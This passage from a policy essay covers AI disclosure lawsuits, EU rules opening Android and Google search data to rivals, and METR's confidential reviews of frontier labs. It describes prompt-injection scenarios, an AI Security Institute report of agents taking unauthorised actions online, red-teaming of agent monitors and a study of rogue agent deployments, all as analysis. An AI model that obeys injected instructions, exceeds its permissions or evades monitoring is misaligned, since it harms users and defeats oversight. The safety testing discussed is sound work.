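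The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Judge Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. Someone who wants medical advice, for instance, may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. The judge suggested that AB 2013 might pass the lenient *Zauderer* test, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but he did not find that it was likely to.

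### The appeal

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse that decision. It argued that California's interest amounted to "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) asks the judges to apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about products. A brief from AI researchers makes a more practical point: undisclosed training data can hide the fact that a model has already seen the questions in a test (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). This could happen with a safety test too.

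At the hearing on 18 November, the three judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had published no decision by 28 November. Its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

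The climate decision, issued nine days before the hearing, helps both sides. The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked it for now from requiring reports on indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). A company can measure its own emissions fairly directly, while a report on financial risk requires predictions and opinions. If judges apply a similar distinction to AI, a duty to publish test scores or report a break-in would be easier to defend than a duty to publish an opinion about how likely a catastrophe is, and SB 53 requires both kinds of information.

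Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on training-data disclosures could affect far more than training data. The greatest danger to SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be a ruling that such disclosures aren't commercial speech. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that the reports California required from social media companies on how they moderate posts weren't commercial speech, and it applied strict scrutiny. California would try to distinguish safety reports because they describe a product's dangers rather than a company's views on hate speech or politics.

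### Musser's advice to lawmakers

Musser doesn't claim to know how courts will rule, but he makes four suggestions to reduce the risk that they strike down a disclosure law. The first is not to rely on disclosure for every problem. Disclosing that a dataset is biased doesn't stop discrimination, and companies might prefer a clear numerical standard that they could meet without revealing their data.

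He also advises legislators not to promise secrecy that they may later want to withdraw. If a developer needs a licence to operate a model, legislators could specify from the start that officials may publish what the developer submits. This approach follows *Monsanto*, but some scholars think a state can't make a company give up property rights in exchange for a licence. Regulators may also learn less, because a developer that expects its documents to be published will write them more cautiously.

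The suggestion Musser considers perhaps most important is to give companies a way to claim compensation outside the federal courts, such as arbitration. This would make it much less likely that a judge would strike down a whole law, as happened in Massachusetts. It could also make legislators more careful about what they force companies to publish. Compensation normally covers what the owner loses, not what others gain. If publishing a testing procedure cost its owner $1 million in lost advantage, a state might willingly pay that to let the public judge the test. It would be much more reluctant to pay $5 billion to publish a training method.

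The pesticide scheme doesn't transfer easily to AI, though. The EPA knew which competitor had relied on Monsanto's studies and could make that competitor pay. When a state posts a method online, nobody knows who will use it, so taxpayers would probably have to pay. An arbitrator would also have to guess how long the method would have stayed secret, since a rival might have discovered it independently a few months later.

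Finally, Musser tells regulators to be ready to defend their laws in court. The government sometimes owes nothing for property it takes in an emergency, and states have more freedom to restrict property when protecting public health. He thinks both principles could arguably cover a requirement that frontier developers share their safety-testing procedures. No court has yet applied them to AI in this way.

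### Secrets about danger

It would be strange if the public had to pay a company to learn that the company was putting it at risk. The Court partly addressed this problem in a footnote in *Monsanto*, explaining that a trade secret is valuable because of the advantage it gives over competitors. If customers stop buying a pesticide because published data show it is harmful, the manufacturer loses money, but that loss isn't a taking of a trade secret.

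In the earlier example, a developer's model broke into a hospital network in 14 of 40 tests. If the state published that result and customers left because the model was dangerous, the developer would have no takings claim for the lost sales. It might have one for any advantage that rivals gained from learning how capable the model was, but they couldn't learn how to build it from a success rate. The developer would have a much stronger claim if the state published the testing procedure, which rivals could copy.

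The Supreme Court has also treated dangerous products differently. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government cited *Monsanto* to defend taking part of farmers' raisin crops, arguing that the farmers had accepted this as a condition of selling raisins. The Court rejected the comparison, partly because *Monsanto* concerned disclosing the hazards of dangerous substances. A model that can break into hospitals is also dangerous, which makes it more like a pesticide than like raisins. Hattingh similarly thinks laws about catastrophic risk are safer from constitutional challenge than AB 2013, because the public's interest is more immediate and these laws exempt trade secrets. xAI itself complains that AB 2013 doesn't require developers to warn anyone of dangers.

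But calling something a matter of public health isn't enough to justify forced publication. Massachusetts lost even though its law dealt with cigarettes, which kill people. The law covered every additive, harmless or not, and the judge who wrote the lead opinion wasn't convinced that publishing the lists would do much good. A state would be in a stronger position if officials had to decide whether the public needed each particular secret. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on drug prices that works in roughly this way, and xAI tried to distinguish that case from its own by pointing out that AB 2013 requires no such decision. The public-interest exception that Hattingh proposed for SB 53 would also depend on the particular secret.

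Even when the danger is real, developers can reasonably reply that officials can often deal with it without telling competitors. A regulator could read the full testing procedure in confidence and publish only its opinion of the test. This is a good argument against publishing the procedure if the regulator is competent and independent, but a much weaker argument for hiding the 14 successful break-ins from the hospitals.

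## When must a firm open its products to rivals?

A law that made a developer publish its testing procedure would still let it decide who uses its model, but a duty to deal with competitors would take away part of that choice. Competition law seldom imposes such a duty, even on a monopolist. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court gave three reasons for this restraint: firms invest less if they have to share what they build, judges are poorly suited to setting a price and supervising the arrangement for years, and rivals who are forced to negotiate with each other may start to collude.

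### Ski passes and telephone lines

For years, skiers in Aspen, Colorado, could buy one pass for all four of the area's mountains. One company owned three and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. In 1978 the larger company ended the joint pass after Highlands refused a fixed share of the revenue that was smaller than its past share. The larger company then refused to sell its lift tickets to Highlands, even at the full retail price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years.

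The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The larger company had ended a voluntary arrangement that customers liked and had given up sales to do it, which suggested that it cared more about hurting its rival than about making money. It also had no convincing business reason. It said it didn't want to be associated with Highlands' skiing, which it considered inferior, but the Court thought skiers could judge that for themselves.

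In *Trinko*, a 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. A customer of one competitor alleged that Verizon had filled that competitor's orders badly. The Court rejected the antitrust claim. Verizon had never chosen to share its network, so its reluctance didn't show that it was sacrificing profit, and regulators were already enforcing the 1996 law. The Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

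A monopolist can cite a security risk as a business reason for refusing to deal, but neither case sets a separate test for security. The other side can try to show that the reason is a pretext. Courts rarely reach that question, because they rarely find a duty to deal.

Suppose a developer has sold a coding start-up access to its model for two years, then cuts off access when the start-up launches a competing model. The start-up could rely on *Aspen*, but it would first have to prove that the developer had monopoly power, which is difficult while several companies sell similar models. The developer could also reply that the start-up was distilling its model. A start-up that never had an account would have almost no case.

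### Europe's wider duty

European law forbids a dominant firm to abuse its position. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network, the only one that covered the whole country. The European Court of Justice set a very strict test. The larger publisher would have to agree only if all of these were true:

- its refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper;
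- it had no objective justification for refusing;
- the network was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

Readers could also get the newspaper by post or from kiosks, so it had little hope of meeting this test.

Microsoft lost under a similar test in 2007. It had refused to give makers of rival server software the information they needed to work fully with Windows. Because Microsoft claimed intellectual property in that information, the EU's General Court (then called the Court of First Instance) also asked whether the refusal held back new products that customers might want, and it counted lost technical progress toward that requirement. Microsoft argued that disclosure would weaken its incentive to innovate. The court wasn't persuaded, partly because rivals would learn how to connect to Windows without seeing its source code.

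The Court of Justice went further in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025. Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel asked Google to make Android Auto work with an app for finding and booking charging points, and Google refused. The Court held that the indispensability test doesn't apply to a platform that its owner built for outside companies to use as well. Refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse even if the app could survive without it, provided that access would make the app more attractive to consumers.

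Under the judgment, Google could also refuse if the app would compromise the platform's integrity or the security of its use, or if making the two work together was technically impossible, but it would have to prove this. Google couldn't refuse merely because it had not yet written the necessary software, although it could ask for a reasonable time to do so and, where appropriate, payment.

Frontier developers sell outside programmers access to their models, so they look more like Google than like the Austrian publisher. If a developer became dominant, a rival seeking access might not have to prove that the developer's model was indispensable.

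Enel waited more than six years for that ruling. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead sets duties in advance for the largest digital platforms, and a rival doesn't have to prove dominance or indispensability. The European Commission designates the companies that must comply as "gatekeepers". *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that the DMA doesn't expressly list AI assistants and chatbots among the services it covers. The DMA has affected AI mainly through older products, especially phones and search engines.

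### Eleven Android functions

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued two decisions that specify how Google must meet its existing duties under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google's assistant, Gemini, has full access to Android, while rival assistants have only restricted access. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android devices.

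One decision opens eleven functions to rivals, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes individually:

| Purpose | Function | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button | No |
| | A spoken wake word, like "Hey Google" | No |
| Understanding the user's situation | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
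| | Suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Acting for the user | Set tasks inside other apps, such as sending a message | Yes |
| | Screen automation, in which the assistant operates an app as a person would | Yes |
| | Changing the phone's settings | Yes |
| Using the phone's resources | Google's AI models on the phone | No |
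| | The rival's own models on the phone | No |
| | Running in the background | No |

Google must provide all of this for free, including on phones that other companies make, and must make it work as well for rivals as for Gemini. The deadline is 1 August 2027, except that Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. If Google adds a capability to one of these functions, it must give rivals access at the same time as its own services.

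Users decide which assistants to install and what each may access. For the five functions marked "Yes", Google may also give access only to assistants certified as meeting objective standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must start accepting applications. Either Google or an independent certifier can carry out each assessment, which must take no more than four weeks.

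Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause severe and immediate harm to users. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) adds that Google's own services must meet the same conditions, and that users can give an uncertified assistant access on their own phones.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the certification scheme because Google runs it and it covers most of an assistant's valuable features. Rivals can't match Gemini's most useful abilities until they pass. The scheme is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier decision on connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. In that decision, the Commission said that the DMA lets a gatekeeper protect only the "integrity" of its system, and that legislators had considered and rejected wider exceptions for cybersecurity and data protection.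 It also said that a gatekeeper can't justify restrictions by its distrust of outsiders, because nobody else can verify that distrust. But the Commission had good grounds to be more cautious about AI assistants because, unlike headphones, they can open a user's banking app and type in it.

### Google's search data

The other decision requires Google to share search data from January 2027. More than 90% of searches in Europe go through Google, so it learns far more than any competitor about what people look for and which results they choose. Hardly anybody took up Google's earlier offer to share data. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on search, that offer removed 90% to 100% of unique queries from the dataset and excluded AI chatbots.

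Google must now share anonymised records of what people searched for, what results they saw, how those results ranked and what they clicked. It doesn't have to share its search algorithm. Chatbot providers that offer search are eligible for this data, so a frontier developer such as OpenAI could receive it from Google, one of its main competitors.

A recipient must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million. It can receive data for up to five years, and each record must be at least seven days old.

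The price covers what sharing costs Google, plus a return on the capital that sharing requires, capped at Google's average cost of capital. If Google spends €12 million once to build the shared dataset and six search engines are ready to receive it at the start, each would pay €2 million of that cost, plus its own set-up costs and a share of the yearly running costs. Google may add a further margin in exceptional cases, such as when a recipient is itself large enough to be a gatekeeper, but never for small or medium-sized businesses.

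To anonymise the data, Google removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that a recipient can't easily link one person's searches to each other. It deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names and passwords. It also groups records so that at least 1,000 users share the same combination of location, device type and language. The grouping makes it harder to identify people by those details, but the deletions are still needed because a query can identify somebody in other ways.

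Contracts cover some of the remaining risk. Recipients may not try to identify anyone in the data, combine it with other datasets or pass it on. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results systematically. An independent auditor must check each recipient before it gets the full data, again within six months, and then every year. These checks matter because nobody could tell from a finished chatbot whether its maker had used the data for general training.

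Google can also vet companies before sharing anything with them, but it can't turn one away just because it's a competitor. It can assess whether a company poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks. It can exclude companies that are under EU sanctions, are controlled by a country that poses such risks, or can't protect the data adequately outside Europe. It can also ask the Commission to exempt it from supplying a particular company on grounds of public security.

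### Google goes to court and Apple holds back

Google objects to both decisions in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. It argues that assistants already use Android safely because phone makers help to vet them, and that the Android decision gives outside apps powerful permissions without that vetting. It also argues that unfamiliar companies will see people's private searches without adequate anonymisation and without users' knowledge or consent.

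The complaint about consent is stronger for search than for Android. Someone who installs a rival assistant on Android chooses to trust it, whereas the search decision relies on anonymisation rather than asking each user for consent. Google's statement on Android omits how much protection certification could give for the five most sensitive functions, although Google is right that the other six have no such check.

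Google announced on 29 September that it had appealed against both decisions to the General Court. It also asked the court to suspend the search-data order in the meantime, warning of "irreversible harm" (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). To get a suspension, Google must show that it has a credible case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours suspension. Macfarlanes notes that the EU courts have never suspended a duty under the DMA, but thinks Google has a better chance than ByteDance, whose request failed, because Google can't recall data once it has shared them. The court took about three months in similar cases, so a ruling might come shortly before sharing begins. It had not announced a date by 2 November.

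Five weeks before the Google decisions, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it would offer its new assistant, Siri AI, on Macs in the EU but not on iPhones or iPads. It claimed that regulators would make it give any assistant nearly unlimited access to a phone, including the power to read messages and make purchases. Apple had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI while phasing in the intermediary over 18 months.

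The Commission answered that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". According to PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*, the Commission's spokesman said Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of looking for a way to comply. Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026) reports his objection that other assistants wouldn't have an equal chance of being chosen during that time.

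The two sides probably mean the same 18 months. The intermediary could be a genuine safeguard, but a phased launch would have given Siri AI a long head start. Apple's current position at least denies these features to everyone on European iPhones, though this harms the people who own them. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reports that Apple still mentioned talks with Brussels when it released test versions of its iOS 27.3 phone software, but announced no agreement or launch date.

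Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds Apple's worry about outside assistants a little hollow, because Apple still offers Siri AI on the Mac, where people can already run other companies' software with few restrictions. Apple could argue that the danger is greater on a phone, which is more personal and goes everywhere with its owner. But the law explains Apple's choice at least as well. The Commission hasn't designated the Mac's operating system under the DMA, so launching Siri AI there doesn't oblige Apple to give rivals equal access.

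### Telling a real danger from a pretext

A company that profits from keeping rivals out has a reason to exaggerate the danger of letting them in, but the danger may still be real. Screen automation is a good test case for this kind of safety objection. A user might ask an assistant to order everything on a shopping list. The assistant opens the supermarket's app in a separate window, then taps and types in it while the user does something else. Google would be right to worry that an attacker could hide an instruction in a product description, telling the assistant to open the user's email and forward a password.

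If Google is sincere, it should hold Gemini to the same standard as rival assistants, since Gemini reads the same product descriptions and an attacker could trick it in the same way. Google's objection would look like a pretext if Gemini had never passed the test that rivals must take. The measures require equal conditions, but Google drafts the terms and could write them around Gemini's design. Google can fairly ask outside companies to prove who they are, because an unknown company's assistant might come from a criminal, a risk that Gemini doesn't share. Even if Google applied a double standard, the danger could still be real, because both assistants might be unsafe.

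A sincere company should also accept a less restrictive safeguard if one would work. Under the DMA, measures to protect a system's integrity must be "strictly necessary and proportionate". Google could make every assistant ask the user before it spends money or sends anything outside the app it is working in. That would prevent the password theft with little inconvenience to the shopper. Google could also exclude banking apps at first. A total ban on rivals would be justified only if measures like these failed. Certification is less restrictive than a ban, but a four-week assessment for every small update could still be a serious handicap.

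The third question is whether someone independent can verify the risk. Suppose an independent laboratory hides a malicious instruction in 1,000 shopping tasks. Gemini obeys it 10 times, one rival 12 times and another rival 150 times. The difference between 10 and 12 could easily be chance, so Google would have no good reason to exclude the first rival. The second rival's much higher rate would be a strong reason to exclude it. If Gemini also obeyed 150 times, Google should hold back Gemini as well.

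Bologa proposes similar tests, using a malicious meeting invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission the user has withdrawn. Certifiers and the Commission would see the sensitive details. The Android measures are vaguer. Wolters Kluwer points out that they let Google require assistants to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which gives a certifier nothing to measure. Google also approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certifications, and appoints the body that hears appeals, so a rival that fails will reasonably wonder whether it failed on the merits.

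There is good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions. In one set of cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so we can't use these results to estimate how often a phone assistant would misbehave. The results justify requiring certification for screen automation, but not reserving screen automation for Gemini.

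The user's right to opt out of certification is the weakest part of the arrangement. Google warns that scammers could exploit it, and a caller who can persuade someone to share a bank code can probably get them to change a setting too. The option is useful to people who know what they are doing, and a one-day delay before it takes effect might protect many other users.

Live input from the microphone, camera and screen is a harder case. The Commission refused Google's request to restrict it, reasoning that rivals need only the access that Google's own services have. Equal treatment addresses favouritism, but it doesn't control what happens to a recording on an unknown company's servers, and users can't check. Google's objection to opening this function without certification is therefore more convincing than its general complaint, and requiring certification would be much less restrictive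 than refusing access. Google can still ask the Commission to add the function to the list of five.

### Who answers for the damage?

Suppose a rival assistant that has passed certification is tidying a user's files when a malicious web page tricks it into deleting ten years of family photographs. Google had to give the assistant access to those files, and the DMA has no rule about who pays for the loss.

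The assistant's maker has the main responsibility, because it controls how the assistant reacts to what it reads. Opening the phone to rivals doesn't exempt those rivals from other laws. If the assistant handles personal data, its maker has its own duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Product Liability Directive, which covers software, lets people claim compensation for lost private data if the product went on the market after 9 December 2026. The user could claim for her lost photographs if the assistant was defective, but she would have to rely on other laws to recover savings that the assistant had sent to a thief.

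Google can't fairly be blamed for opening a function that the law required it to open. The directive provides a defence for defects caused by complying with legal requirements, but the defence is probably narrow here, because the Commission's decision specifies what Google must make possible and leaves the technical design to Google. If the assistant could keep deleting files after the user had withdrawn permission, the fault would be in Google's design. Google would also be partly to blame if it had strong evidence that the assistant was dangerous and didn't use its power to suspend the assistant.

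Google may break the DMA, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, if it suspends an assistant without good reason, but users may get hurt if it waits too long. Making Google liable for all the harm rivals' assistants caused would encourage it to reject them all. But if Google were never liable, it would have little reason to build the access carefully, and accidents with other companies' assistants might even make Gemini look better. It therefore makes sense to hold Google responsible for its own design and for warnings it ignored, and to hold the assistant's maker responsible for the assistant.

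A small company may not have enough money to pay, so lawmakers could require every assistant that can act inside other apps to carry insurance. Google probably couldn't require this, because under the measures it can't add commercial conditions to certification. An independent certifier that skipped its tests should also bear some of the cost, but the directive covers products and may not apply to a company that sells only an assessment.

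The Commission also made choices that affect the risk. If it refuses a safeguard that Google asked for and that would have prevented the harm, it deserves some of the blame. Victims can sue the EU for damages, but they have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of law, and they seldom win.

The search data could cause a similar dispute. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* considers a case in which Google anonymises the data as the Commission prescribed, but a national data protection authority finds the anonymisation inadequate. The authority keeps its powers under the GDPR, so one regulator could require Google to share the data while another objects to how it does so. The two regulators should agree before January on what anonymisation is adequate, because a later correction can't recover data that Google has already shared.

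## Can outsiders check a developer without publishing its secrets?

In a confidential review, an outsider sees a developer's secret evidence but publishes only conclusions, or the parts of the evidence that both sides agree to release. Ideally, the public learns whether the developer is careful while its rivals learn almost nothing. But readers have to trust the reviewer, because hardly anyone else can see the evidence. METR, one of the two organisations that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, has published several such reviews since October 2025. These reviews give a fair idea of how well the method works.

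### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the development of better ones. The faster models improve, the less time anybody has to find out what they can do and prepare for it. The results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included:

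- test scores for models that Anthropic had not released;
- figures on the efficiency of its training and the computing power it used;
- headcount, and how much of the progress came from particular employees;
- staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents;
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Anthropic considered a few items too sensitive to share even with METR, and the interviews avoided some topics for the same reason. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and conversations and didn't ask to run the unreleased models.

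Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the published evidence comes from a composite of many test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it allows only for error in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how hard the tasks are gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before October 2025, which could make the later improvement look faster than it was.

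METR put AI's share of the increase at roughly 80%. If Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own researchers didn't agree on a figure. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers very little weight. That was sensible, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the computers to run it.

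### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text, but METR decided its own conclusions. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

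Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up, he said, risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR.

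This is a good argument for withholding some of the evidence. A rival could copy the training changes that had worked if it learned what they were, and could try to hire the people responsible if it learned their names. The argument is much weaker for withholding measurements of how fast Anthropic is progressing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Those estimates might make a rival hurry, but Anthropic had already let METR publish that its progress had roughly doubled, which probably creates most of the pressure to hurry.

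In a March 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) judged the redactions by how much they removed, whether the company's stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material was important. The November redactions do badly on amount and importance, since they cover most of the best evidence. METR's opinion on the reasons and the balance of interests would be especially useful, because nobody else outside Anthropic has read the passages. In October 2025, METR (2025) found an earlier set of redactions justified on balance. This time, Brinsa notes, METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

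Readers could rely less on METR without the developer revealing anything to rivals. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. A second team of reviewers could also read the same 100 pages and publish only whether and where it disagreed with METR.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued for a stricter standard six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that outsiders may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should see enough evidence to form their own view on hard scientific questions without having to trust the evaluator's judgement. Otherwise it is very hard to tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, and a company can get away with hiring the friendly one. She thinks METR's account of the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard. The Anthropic assessment clearly didn't, although METR had far more access.

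### Two versions of the same report

A reviewer can still catch things that readers of the public documents could not. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than a doubling. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

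The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

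METR had been harsher in May, when it reviewed the February edition of the same report. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but METR (2026) found this inadequately supported. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and too few possible answers, and it counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

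METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the model's record since release suggested so. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report. A company can reach the right conclusion about a danger through reasoning that would not have revealed a mistake, and a reviewer who only endorsed or rejected the conclusion would miss that flaw.

METR wrote a second review in anticipation of Anthropic's planned corrections to the public report. METR still recommended its first review to readers so they could see what Anthropic had originally submitted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. This gap is significant because a company can avoid scrutiny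 of its redactions by leaving the material out of the report from the start.

Reviewers can also test a company's safeguards instead of reading about them. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. A company can't easily dispute such a result, and the public can learn that the monitoring had weaknesses without learning what they were.

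### The pilot that companies could leave

METR had less independence in its first joint assessment, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. It then wrote a single public report, after the companies had approved what non-public information it could use. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it hard to shut down.

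The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could leave silently at any time before it had approved any of its non-public information for use. Suppose eight companies joined such a review and the two with the worst results left. The public would read about six fairly careful companies and not know that two more had taken part. Nothing suggests that any company left this pilot, but under its terms METR couldn't have told the public if one had.

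Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it reported that no important information was missing apart from the cases it noted. By November its policy was to disclose any use of redaction rights. The pilot's apparent greater openness is therefore misleading, because although the companies removed less that mattered to METR's conclusions, METR told readers less about what they removed.

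METR was unusually frank about its dependence on good relations with the companies. It said this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit. It also affected smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out such a claim is normal editing, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back may judge more claims weak and irrelevant than it otherwise would, perhaps without noticing. METR stood by its conclusions but called for clearer standards.

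### Who picks, pays and dismisses the reviewer

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so no single developer could bankrupt it by ending an arrangement. However, AI companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. A developer that objected to a review could withdraw that access, and an evaluator of frontier models can do little without it.

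On 15 October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these in public without revealing what they cover.

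METR's terms are the exception so far. CNA describes three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the August risk report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, is at that level. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

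Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out some conditions for independence. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The rules are sensible, but Anthropic applies them itself, and they don't cover every conflict. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which has agreed to join Nvidia. Nvidia releases its own AI models, so as its subsidiary, Hugging Face would need very strict internal barriers before it could read a developer's secrets. Another evaluator belongs to Accenture, a large consultancy that might hope to win other work from the companies its evaluator reviews.

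Accounting has had the same problem. In 2000, the firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and took the choice of auditor away from executives.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, also provides good evidence about who should choose and pay reviewers. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within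 the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Measuring smoke is also far simpler than judging whether an AI model is dangerous. But people reviewing AI models have more room for judgement, which probably makes bias in the developer's favour harder to detect.

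| Reviewer | Who picks | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR in the early 2026 pilot | METR and each company, by agreement | METR's donors | The company, silently until it approves information for release |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, since no law requires the arrangement |
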